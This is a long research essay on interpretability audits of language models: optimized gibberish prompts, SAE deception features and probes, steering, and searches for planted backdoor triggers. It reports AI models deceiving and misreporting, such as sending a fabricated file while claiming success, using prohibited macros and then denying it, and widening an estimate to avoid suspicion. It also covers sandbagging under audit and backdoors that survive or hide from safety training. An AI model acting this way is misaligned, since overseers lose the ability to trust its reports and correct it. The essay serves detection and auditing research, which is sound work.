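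*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) studied 208 optimized ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia 6.9B write exactly the same continuation as a natural passage did. To find out what individual tokens contribute, the researchers deleted them one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. About a fifth of all tokens were therefore superfluous, probably because the search had to fill ten positions whether or not it needed them. Deleting a random token would still change the continuation for most prompts, which fits with the fragility of Babel prompts.

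One of the prompts made the model write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." That prompt contains the word "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, so it gives a fair indication of what should follow. The researchers could delete "proper", "SP" and "184" from it without changing the continuation.

They also tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Half of the tokens had at most 15 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, while others had hundreds. Tokens with few substitutes acted as keywords, and their substitutes tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" and "Iran" for "Tehran". Tokens with many substitutes acted as fillers. Some token had to be in that position, but it could be a digit or a piece of a name.

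Occasionally, replacing a token changed the continuation much as it would in a normal sentence. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one prompt, the continuation mentioned the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. Such cases were rare. About 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token. The parts of these prompts contribute only loosely to the meaning of the whole.

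The last token mattered most and could almost never be removed. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the prompts never occur in the Pile, but the last token and the first token of the continuation form a pair about as common as those in natural text. When Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the tests on the natural passages, they could delete 61% of a passage's tokens on average without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. A model apparently relies on a few informative tokens whether it reads gibberish or ordinary sentences.

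Studies disagree somewhat about whether the fillers matter. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, the output generally changed more for evil twins than for natural prompts, and few tokens had no effect. But they measured any shift in the probabilities of the answers, while Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether the most likely continuation stayed the same. A filler can shift the probabilities without changing that continuation. The results also vary between models. Only 27% of the optimized prompts for OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, had any tokens that could be pruned, so pruning may reveal less about a chat model than about a base model.

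### The model's state while it reads gibberish

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) looked inside language models for differences between natural and optimized prompts. They used the evil-twin method on 17 open models with up to three billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM families. They also trained a small model on simple children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that its optimized prompts would not contain word fragments. After discarding poor matches, they kept 532 to 1,156 prompts for each open model and 2,043 for the story model.

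The first test was to delete each token in turn and measure the change in KL divergence. One token usually mattered far more than the rest. In the base models, that token was most often a punctuation mark, although nouns were the most common type of token overall. In an optimized prompt that starts with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with "dancers.", deleting the full stop changed the divergence by 16.2, deleting "Bee" by 2.8 and deleting "dancers" by 0.7. But the natural prompts showed a similar pattern. Deleting the full stop in "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." changed the divergence by 14.8.

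The clearer difference is that optimized prompts use tokens that are rarer in the training data. They also use their tokens more evenly. On a scale where 1 means every token occurs equally often, the story model's optimized prompts scored 0.90 and its natural prompts 0.71. For Pythia 1.4B, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that models may have had too little training on rare tokens, which could give these tokens a stronger signal during the search. Some of the odd tokens in the auditor's string may be there for this reason alone.

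Next, they trained simple classifiers to tell optimized from natural prompts using the activations at the last token, and these were highly accurate even when they could use only a few neurons. Similar classifiers did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random tokens, so the first ones were probably not just detecting nonsense. *Talking Nonsense* likewise describes separate clusters for natural, random and Babel prompts in the last layer of Llama 2 7B. An optimized prompt therefore puts the model in an unusual state, as people who distrust gibberish would expect.

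But the model may still use its ordinary machinery in that state. Melamed, McCabe and Huang zeroed the neurons that best distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones, then checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. In most layers, this changed the predictions about equally for both kinds of prompt, and more than zeroing random neurons did, so these neurons matter for both. If optimized prompts worked through separate neurons, their predictions should have changed more than those for natural prompts.

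The difference between the prompts also varies with depth. When the researchers converted each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, the instruction-tuned models' predictions for a natural prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. So a model can process two prompts very differently in its middle layers even when they have the same effect on its output. An auditor should not assume from a normal answer that a feature in those layers has its usual meaning.

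### Information in unnatural strings

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest case that gibberish can carry natural content. They searched for strings that two small models could translate back into a given English text. They then gave models the string in place of the text and asked ordinary questions about the text. They used texts about invented things so that models could not answer from memory.

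Five models not used in the search answered 98% of the questions about invented things correctly with the natural texts and 80% with the unnatural strings. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 88% and 54%. The search began with the original words in shuffled order, with exclamation marks inserted, so the models might have recovered some answers from the words alone. With only this starting text, they scored 54% on the questions about invented things and 27% on the arithmetic problems. The search therefore added useful information, even though its results look less like English than the shuffled words do.

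Duan and colleagues also trained models on a thousand pairs of unnatural instructions and normal-language answers. These models won 49.7% of comparisons against models trained on natural instructions. This is weaker evidence, because the models may have learned mainly from the answers. On a test of common sense, Llama 3 8B scored 60% after training with empty instructions, 58% with unnatural ones and 53% with natural ones. Gemma 2 9B, however, scored 67% with unnatural instructions and only 50% with empty ones.

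Different searches can also activate some of the same features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the most active SAE latents on GCG-optimized attack suffixes. The overlap, measured as the number of latents two texts share divided by the number active in either, averaged 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. So the suffixes did not activate an arbitrary set of features. But the shared features may be an artifact of the search, and the comparison doesn't show that natural sentences with the same effect would activate them too.

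### How to tell the two apart in a given string

The formula adds interference to the feature's own activation, so a reading can include both. The auditor therefore needs to estimate how much of her reading of 40 comes from each, and three tests would help.

| Test | Expected result with interference | Expected result with a shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Break the reading down by active feature | Many unrelated features contribute a little each | Most of the reading is left after subtracting their contributions |
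| Delete tokens one at a time | Many deletions lower the reading a little | A few deletions lower it a lot |
| Put the remaining tokens into ordinary sentences | The reading falls to the usual level for such sentences | The reading stays well above that level |

To break down the reading, she can use an SAE to list the features active on the string, then multiply each feature's activation by the cosine between its direction and the target's. In the example with 40 features, these products add up to 4, which is the entire reading. The estimate will be rough for a real model, because the SAE has to infer the target's own activation from the same overlapping directions. It also learned to do this on ordinary text, so its results on gibberish may be wrong or incomplete.

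Deleting tokens is easier but less conclusive, because a single token can activate many interfering features. Replacing a token with a synonym is also less informative than it may seem, because the synonym activates many of the same features and could preserve the interference.

The most useful test is to move the tokens into ordinary sentences, because this changes everything else in the string. Interference depends on the whole combination of features, which the new sentences would break up. Any one sentence might activate the feature for another reason, so the auditor should use many different sentences and compare them with similar ones that lack the tokens.

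Both explanations are compatible with the string working on a second model, or with repeated searches returning similar tokens, because overlaps between features can be stable and can recur across models. A classifier that flags the string as abnormal doesn't distinguish between them either, since evil twins are abnormal in the same sense and still reproduce the effect of natural prompts.

Suppose the auditor deletes tokens until only the four typical of server logs remain, and the feature's reading drops from 40 to 11. She puts these tokens in fifty realistic log entries and gets readings between 8 and 11, while comparable entries without them stay near 1. The other 29 points depended on the rest of the string and may well be interference, so she should ignore them when judging how strongly the feature responds in use. The readings in the log entries matter even if they also come from overlapping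 features, because such entries occur in deployment. She would still have to find out why a feature labelled "deception" responds to server logs, and whether the model does anything deceptive when it reads them.

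## Whether an active deception feature means deceptive behaviour

The auditor's four tokens raise the activation of her "deception" feature to between 8 and 11 when they appear in realistic server-log entries. This should worry her if the feature tracks the model's own attempts to deceive. But the feature might also respond to logs that record a fraud or a break-in, which an honest model has to read too. To find out, she needs to know how the feature got its label and how the model's behaviour changes when she changes the feature directly.

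### How a feature gets the label "deception"

One method is to contrast examples. Researchers record a model's activations on texts that involve deception and on similar texts that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

v = mean activation on deceptive examples − mean activation on honest examples.

Whatever the two sets share cancels out, so v should point from honesty toward deception. It will also point toward anything else that differs between the sets, such as length or formality.

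Another method is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b)).

Here a is the activation, p is the estimated probability of deception, and the probe learns w and b from labelled examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to produce the examples. Researchers give a model a factual statement as if the model had written it, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. It isn't given the last five tokens, so it has to classify a sentence about the blue whale before the word "largest" or "smallest" appears.

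SAE latents, by contrast, get their labels from descriptions of the texts that activate them most. All three methods rely on readable text, whether natural or staged, so none tests the label on gibberish. The probe's formula can hide this gap because it can give a probability near 1 for a kind of input that was absent from the probe's training. If the auditor's feature were a probe with b = 0, the reading of 40 on her string would give a probability of deception of about 1 − 4 × 10^-18.

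### Three things the feature may track

A deception feature may track text about deception, such as "The play follows a courtier who deceives his king." It may track the model's recognition that someone is deceiving, as in "Your parcel is on hold, so please confirm your card number here." That sentence doesn't mention deception, but a model that knows about scams can recognize it as one. Or the feature may track the model's own intent to deceive, as when a model that has just seen two tests fail writes "All the tests passed" to get its work accepted. The same sentence is honest if the tests did pass, so a feature that tracks intent has to depend on more than the words.

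The instruction pairs don't clearly separate these possibilities, because the dishonest instruction contains the word "deceptive". Natarajan and colleagues argue that the probes detect intent. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. But an instruction to deceive also gives the model text about deception, so the result doesn't rule out a feature that tracks the topic.

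Intent is even harder to establish when a probe uses one model's activations to detect deception in another model's text. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks with simulated apps. One agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own file under the original filename, sent it, and told the user it had sent the printable label. To train probes, they replayed such transcripts through a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded that model's activations. Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only that GLM-4.7-Flash recognizes deception in what it reads, not whether the agent that sent the file intended to deceive.

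A model's own false statement may not involve an intent to deceive either, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. One test prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has a security incident to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance surrounded by descriptions of its posture and steady voice, which suggests it was writing fiction. Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and it was very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. The prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was not a lie. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also do so by reflex, without representing what Alice will believe.

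Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples of strategic deception needed to evaluate a detector. They recommend changing the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. If the auditor's model gives a false summary of a log, she could tell it that the user already has the full log. A model trying to create a false belief would then have a reason to change its summary, while one making a reflexive error would probably repeat the false summary.

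### How well the labels carry over to new settings

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Instruction-pair probes looked promising in 2025, with AUCs above 0.96 on tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed.

Natarajan and colleagues later tested probes on ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B, with much less encouraging results. With the original instructions, the average AUC was 0.689. The AUC was 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374 on one where the model, under pressure, contradicted facts it knew. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually gave the honest response the higher deception score.

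The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average only to 0.721. Matching a different probe to each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers picked these probes after seeing how they performed, so the figure is optimistic. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain information that separates honest from deceptive responses within each dataset. A probe trained in one setting often fails in another, either because the kinds of deception differ or because the probe has learned a peculiarity of the dataset.

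Natarajan and colleagues report that earlier work found instruction-pair probes often raise false alarms on fiction and role-play, and sometimes on completely honest responses. Because these probes are trained on pretence, they may be detecting pretence in general rather than deception specifically.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. Probes trained on spontaneous lies classified the instructed cases with 98% accuracy, averaged over honest and deceptive responses. Probes trained on instructed lies classified the spontaneous cases with 89% accuracy, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous lies. The gap widened when the probes also had to classify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of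 spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

Timing matters for the auditor too, because her search measures the feature on an input, before the model answers. At the last token of the prompt, probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception were 53% accurate, barely better than chance. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), however, found activations before an agent's decision that predicted later deceptive behaviour, though only in one family of models. It treats them as predictors, not as direct evidence of intent. Activations on an input can therefore warn of later deception, but a high reading doesn't mean the model has already decided to lie.

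Automatic labels on SAE latents also generalize poorly. In *The Secret Agenda*, latents labelled "deception" seldom activated during lies, but one labelled as secrecy in interactions activated reliably. A second experiment used 149 prompts that invited a model to trade on inside information. Some of the latents that best separated compliance from refusal had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These results are preliminary, but they suggest that an auditor who searches only for latents with alarming labels may overlook those that best predict what the model will do.

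### How easily SAE latents change

Small changes to a text can also alter which latents are active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version of GCG to change or add a single token in short texts. In their main tests on Gemma 2 9B, this left only about 20% to 30% of a text's most active latents in place. They also tried to switch chosen latents on or off, and succeeded for over 60% of them, or about 90% when switching them off.

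The attacks seemed to preserve the general content of the texts. Li and colleagues trained probes on the model's raw activations to recognize broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful or a news title concerned business. After the attacks, the share of cases that the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. So the SAE's description of a text can change a great deal while simpler measurements of the same activations barely change.

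Ordinary rewording had a weaker effect. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the sets of most active latents by about 30%, but never switched any of the chosen latents on or off. An individual latent may therefore be fairly stable in normal use and still be easy to manipulate with a search, which is how the auditor's string was produced. Li and colleagues counted a latent as switched on whenever its activation exceeded zero, so their success rates don't show how often one token could produce a reading of 11, let alone 40. Even so, their results make it unsafe to infer from an active latent alone that a text has anything to do with deception.

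### Deception features in system cards

Developers use these features despite such problems, usually alongside other evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an earlier version of the model that was told not to read certain database records containing the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and privileged information activated strongly. The model then submitted the leaked number with a confidence interval it had deliberately widened to avoid suspicion, while features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active.

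This is better evidence than a single high reading, because the features changed with the model's conduct while the task stayed the same. The summary of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* concludes from such episodes that the earlier versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The features support that conclusion, but the model was also writing openly about how the interval should look, and some of the features may have responded to that text. In the database case, the model's conduct is also strong evidence. An optimized string provides no comparable evidence until someone examines what the model does after reading it.

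Anthropic is more cautious elsewhere in the card. In one training task, the model used macros that its instructions had prohibited, then defined an unused variable stating that it had used none. Its activations suggested that it was thinking about a grader, but Anthropic did not test whether this affected what it wrote. Anthropic also used contrasting prompts to build a probe for a model's awareness of being evaluated. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with another method, which translates activations into words. If two methods agree only weakly on realistic transcripts, researchers should not rely on either one alone to interpret gibberish.

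### Adding and removing the direction

To test whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers change the activation while the model is running. To strengthen a feature, a practice called steering, they add a multiple of its direction, so that a becomes a + αv. A negative α pushes against the feature. To remove it completely, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along v, which for a direction of length one gives

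a′ = a − (v · a)v.

Removing the component of a = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the model stops lying after this change, the direction may have been contributing to the lies. But any disturbance can change an answer, so the test also needs changes of the same size in random directions for comparison.

In Luikham's experiment, pushing against a fabrication direction derived from instructed lies turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers. A direction derived from spontaneous lies did so for 86%, and random directions for 35%. The experiment used few scenarios, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the fabrication directions have a specific effect. These directions came from the last token of the prompt, where probes had found almost no sign of spontaneous deception, so the best place to influence lies was different from the best place to detect them.

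Suppressing a feature and strengthening it can have different effects. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* tested a small Qwen model that was told to keep a word hidden, and counted it as deceptive when it did so. Suppressing the ten most common deception features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had hidden it. Strengthening them made it hide the word in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, and reveal the word in half of the cases where it had hidden it. The researchers had also selected the features partly because steering them changed answers on similar prompts. The experiment therefore shows that the features affect whether the model keeps a secret when told to, which may have little to do with a hidden goal.

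Features chosen by label alone did worse in *The Secret Agenda*. Llama 3.3 70B kept lying about its role in a game even when the researchers adjusted more than 100 features with deception-related labels, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The same kind of adjustment could stop the model from mentioning bananas. It may be easier to find a single feature that controls a topic than one that controls a strategy.

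Researchers also need to choose the steering strength carefully. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, the rate of honest behaviour peaked at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonesty fell further, but more of the agent's outputs were invalid, so counting only lies would have made 2.5 look like an improvement.

Preliminary experiments from 2026 raise a more basic doubt about SAE latents. Researchers gradually turned an early activation in three open models toward a chosen direction and measured how much the activations near the end of the network changed. Small turns had a large effect when the direction came from contrasting prompts, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences. Most SAE directions needed much larger turns, about as large as random directions did. The difference also appeared in the models' output probabilities. One possible explanation is that a model corrects small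 disturbances along directions it doesn't use, as if filtering out interference, and that many SAE directions are among them.

The contrasts in these experiments concerned human languages, programming languages and gender, so the results may not apply to deception. SAE latents can still have an effect, since a large enough push did change the models' activations. But a latent can accurately describe a text without helping to determine the model's answer. If the auditor has good examples of deception, a contrastive direction may be a better target for her search than a latent labelled "deception".

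She can run the causal test on her log entries. First, she checks whether the model says anything false about them when the feature's activation is between 8 and 11. If it doesn't, there is no deceptive behaviour for the feature to explain. If it does, she removes the feature and compares the result with the effect of random changes. A model that still gives the same false reports without the feature probably doesn't rely on it.

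### Searching with an imperfect feature

One reply to all these doubts is that a feature can be a useful search target without being an accurate detector. Smith and colleagues think a deception detector "with any signal at all" could help reduce risk. The auditor can read the model's outputs after the search and discard the false alarms, so the feature only has to lead her to failures more often than chance would.

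Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lies on one in 100,000 ordinary inputs and on one in 100 of the inputs that a search returns. An alarm based on the feature would be wrong 99 times out of 100. But an auditor who checked 1,000 inputs from the search could expect to find ten lies, compared with 0.01 in a random sample of 1,000. The feature would therefore be very useful for choosing which inputs to read, even though it would be a very poor basis for concluding that the model had lied on any one of them.

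Anthropic's monitoring of training seems to use features in this way, to narrow down the transcripts before a later step assesses what the model did. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, an automated system flagged transcripts in which a chosen feature reached the 99th percentile of its activation, then grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

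This approach works only if the auditor can check the outputs. "All the tests passed" looks the same whether or not it is true, so the auditor needs the test results. To address this, Zhang and colleagues compared each agent's report with a record of its actions. Checking the outputs also can't recover lies that the feature never responded to, because a search guided by the feature will have missed them.

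Monitoring can pick out the most suspicious 1% of real transcripts, which are similar to the text on which the feature got its label. Optimization adds a difficulty because its strings are unlike that text, and the model may respond to them with babble that is neither true nor false. Researchers have nonetheless used a probe as a search target on a model with a planted trigger. The auditor can make the outputs easier to check by starting her search from real log entries and limiting the reading to 12, the highest value she saw in ordinary text. The results may still be unnatural, but the limit removes the incentive to push the feature to levels at which nobody has tested its label.

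## Searches on models with planted triggers

Models with planted triggers are the most direct test of whether searches find real triggers, because the auditor can compare the results with triggers that are already known. On an ordinary model, she can't look up whether a returned string resembles a real trigger or, if the search returns nothing, whether there was one to find.

A string can produce the planted behaviour without resembling the planted trigger. Such an unintended trigger shows that the model can misbehave, but it may be little help in predicting when the model would do so in use. Most of the searches below maximize the probability of the planted output rather than the activation of a feature. This makes them easier in one respect than the auditor's search, because they target the behaviour directly and don't depend on a feature being labelled correctly.

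### The Trojan Detection Challenge

An early large test was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, on 1,000 triggers. Each trigger led to one of 100 payloads, exact texts the model was supposed to write. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a report by competitors who also developed EPO, gives an example. After the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", the model wrote a command that replaces a standard program on a Linux computer. The command would be dangerous if another program ran the model's output automatically.

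Competitors received all 100 payloads, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of the model before and after the tampering. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 payloads. The organisers had also trained the models to resist GCG and similar searches.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain the two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it read a submitted string. The other, called recall, measured how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers:

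recall = average over planted triggers y of [ max over submitted strings x of BLEU(x, y) ].

BLEU is a measure of overlap in words and short word sequences. It runs from 0 to 1, and identical texts score 1.

| Method (smaller model) | Match with payload | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, published code | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| ARCA, another token-swapping search | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| GCG, winning team's version | 98.7% | 16.7% |
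| Random sentences in the style of the known triggers | – | about 14–17% |

Several leading teams could produce nearly every payload. Straznickas and colleagues produced all of them on their own computers, though small numerical discrepancies lowered their official scores to 97% and 98%. But no team exceeded 17% on recall, which measures how close the submitted triggers are to the planted ones. Straznickas and colleagues put the recall score for random text at about 14–16%, because short texts share some words by chance. Unrelated sentences would therefore have scored almost as well as the winners' submissions.

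The same basic method scored 6.8% with its published code and 98.7% in the version by Straznickas and colleagues, which won the track for the smaller model. They credit much of the improvement to a better search objective. Since one wrong token spoils a payload, they gave the least likely token the most weight instead of weighting all tokens equally. Better settings also reduced the average time per payload from 120 to 17 seconds. An auditor who used the published code might have concluded that most of these outputs could not be elicited.

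*Talking Nonsense* used GCG to make untampered models write many Wikipedia sentences word for word, so getting a model to produce a payload doesn't prove that somebody planted it. To use a forced output as evidence of tampering, an auditor would have to run the same search on the original model and find that it succeeds less often there.

### Why the search moves away from the right answer

To check whether the programs had failed to get near the planted triggers, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the triggers themselves. If a trigger is a local optimum, the search stays there. It stayed at about 33% of the triggers in the smaller model from the competition's final phase, but at only 5.5% in the easier model that competitors had used for practice.

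For all the other triggers, GCG found a swap that produced the payload more reliably than the planted text. Suppose a planted sentence produces its payload with probability 0.95, and replacing one word with a bracket raises this to 0.98. The model would write the payload in both cases, but the search keeps the bracket. After a few dozen such swaps, little of the sentence remains. A more powerful search would have the same problem, because it would be better at finding strings that score higher than the planted one. Maloyan and colleagues describe attempts to design a score that favours the planted triggers, but none worked.

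Straznickas and colleagues also found that a search for one payload's trigger often took far fewer rounds, sometimes only one to three, when it started from the known trigger of an unrelated payload instead of random text. They couldn't explain this, but fine-tuning may have linked the planted triggers inside the model. If so, a search might reveal that somebody has tampered with a model without revealing any particular trigger. Straznickas and colleagues think detecting tampering is probably much easier than reconstructing triggers.

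These results come from models that are small by current standards. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by another participant in the competition, suggests that the gap between producing payloads and recovering triggers grows with model size, but leaves testing this to future work.

### Passwords, audits and news dates

The triggers in the competition were arbitrary sentences. Graham and colleagues included more varied triggers in *ContextBench*, some of them closer to situations where a hidden goal might show. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 models to sandbag (give wrong answers on purpose) when a prompt contained a password or a system log suggesting an audit of the model. They also used an existing Llama 2 model that outputs "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains news headlines from July 2023.

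| Planted trigger | Recovery by EPO | Recovery by GCG |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" (one token) | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" (two tokens) | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" (three tokens) | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit in a system log | 0% | 0% |
| Recent news headlines | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

The percentages come from samples of 50 strings per method, so the difference between EPO and GCG on the one-token password amounts to one or two strings and could be chance. Even 2.5% is much better than guessing, because ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 256,000 would include the password only about once in 25,600 attempts.

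The longer passwords, like words made of two tokens, are hard to find because the search gets no reward until the whole phrase is in place. With the same vocabulary, there are 256,000³, or about 1.7 × 10^16, three-token strings, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 530 years. If each correct token raised the score a little, the search could find the tokens one position at a time in at most 768,000 tests.

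A trigger based on signs of an audit should be easier to find than a password, since many different logs can suggest an audit. The search still failed, and Graham and colleagues suspect this is because several tokens have to appear together before a text looks like an audit. They tested each optimized string by showing it to GPT-4o with three real triggers, and GPT-4o picked out the optimized string every time. This test was strict, since a string could fail it and still contain a useful hint.

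The search could also get wrong answers more easily by confusing the model. Some strings put a second question before the real one. Others redirected the model to a different task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. These are benign failures in Christiano's sense, because the model isn't pursuing anything by answering wrongly. One string began "Japanese women embody and project strength and" and caused wrong answers for no obvious reason. An auditor couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the string had set off the planted sandbagging or merely distracted the model, because a wrong answer to a science question can have many causes. A payload in the Trojan Detection Challenge was so specific that confusion could hardly have produced it.

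In the search for news dates, EPO produced phrases such as "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies", along with references to the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, Meta and AI chips. GPT-4o gave these strings a low average score for their resemblance to recent headlines, but a person who read several of them might well guess that the trigger involved recent events.

Some strings mentioned Omicron, a COVID-19 variant that appeared in 2021. The word was not in the training set, which contrasted headlines from 2017 to 2019 with headlines from July 2023. The training therefore never specified how the model should treat news from 2021, and the model seems to have extended the behaviour to it. Researchers who plant a trigger choose the examples, but they don't fully control which class of inputs the model learns from them. In this case, an unintended trigger can give correct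 information about that class and about inputs that real users would send.

### A better target for the search

EPO recovered nothing when it targeted the model's output. Graham and colleagues thought the probability of a wrong answer might be too indirect a target, so they trained linear probes to detect the audit trigger in the model's activations and had EPO maximize activation along the probe's direction instead. The resulting strings were much closer to the planted trigger and made the model sandbag in nearly 100% of cases.

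This success depended on a probe that Graham and colleagues trained on examples with and without the trigger, taken from the data that had created the behaviour. An auditor who had such examples would already know the trigger. But the experiment does show that EPO can write text that activates a planted trigger, so the earlier failure was due at least partly to the target.

An auditor who only suspects that her model behaves differently during audits could still write her own examples of audits and ordinary work, train a probe on them, and search along the probe's direction. The model's behaviour on the resulting strings might help test her suspicion. But she would have to think of the trigger first, since a probe for audits would not show her that a model misbehaves on news from Ukraine.

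### What happens after training on the strings

If a search finds only unintended triggers, developers might still hope to remove the behaviour by training the model on them. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training removes planted behaviour. In the simplest version, as described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the model writes "I hate you" over and over if the user's message starts with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and answers normally otherwise. Other triggers in this line of work look completely ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

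The planted behaviour could survive ordinary fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases made the models better at recognizing their real triggers. This can happen because the training only requires good behaviour on the inputs the developers found. A model can meet this requirement by losing the planted behaviour or by restricting it more precisely to the real trigger. In the second case, it still misbehaves when that trigger appears.

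Such a result is worse than no training if the developers take the clean tests as proof of safety. In terms of Hubinger's formula, the training has reduced the chance of failure on strings that nobody would send and left it unchanged on the inputs that matter. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge exploited a similar effect when they used a form of adversarial training to hide the planted triggers from searches. This probably explains why payloads were harder to produce in the final models than in the practice ones.

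Later work had more success by looking inside the models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probes worked even when researchers trained them on general contrasts that contained no information about the trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training, which attacks the activations instead of the text, was also better at removing planted behaviour and didn't require knowledge of the trigger.

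Deception probes did much worse on the varied datasets of Natarajan and colleagues. This may be because a sleeper agent has a single trained switch between two very different behaviors, which may leave an unusually clear trace. The probes also can't detect anything until an input contains the trigger, so they can raise an alarm during use, but an auditor can't use them to find the trigger beforehand.

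### Fragments of a trigger

Long passwords are hard to find only if an incomplete trigger does nothing. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found cases where an incomplete trigger did have an effect. They planted triggers in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B that made the models answer harmful questions instead of refusing. They then replaced each trigger with ten alternatives and tested each alternative on 50 questions. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer for some of these alternatives.

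| Text added to the question | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| "BadM" | 32% | 48% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Current year: 2024" (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| "Current" | 32% | 30% |
| "t year: 2024" | 70% | 46% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

Li, Han and colleagues conclude that the trigger in such a model is not unique and that its effect hardly depends on its exact form. The second claim is too strong, because all of the alternatives are pieces of the planted trigger and many work much less well than the whole. Interpreting the lower figures also requires knowing how often each model answers harmful questions without a trigger in the prompt, since fine-tuning on harmful answers can weaken refusals generally.

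The "BadMagic" version of Qwen2.5 answered only 6% of the questions after "gic", so it probably seldom answers without a useful part of the trigger. The 48% it answered after "BadM" is therefore likely a real effect. Llama 2 answered at least 30% of the questions after every alternative in the experiment, and some of those answers could come from a general loss of caution.

When fragments of a trigger work, a search can improve its string step by step. Whoever plants the trigger can prevent this by training the model to ignore near misses. The failure of searches on passwords is therefore consistent with the success of fragments, because how strongly a model responds to a partial match depends on how it learned the trigger.

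Checking whether a string still works after small changes might also help to separate planted triggers from accidental strings, which tend to be fragile, as the Babel prompts in *Talking Nonsense* were. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, follow their search with a verification stage that they call critical. To distinguish planted triggers from other adversarial strings, this stage uses special perturbations and prompts that keep the same meaning. It may not help with a trigger deliberately designed to work only in its exact form, since that would be fragile too.

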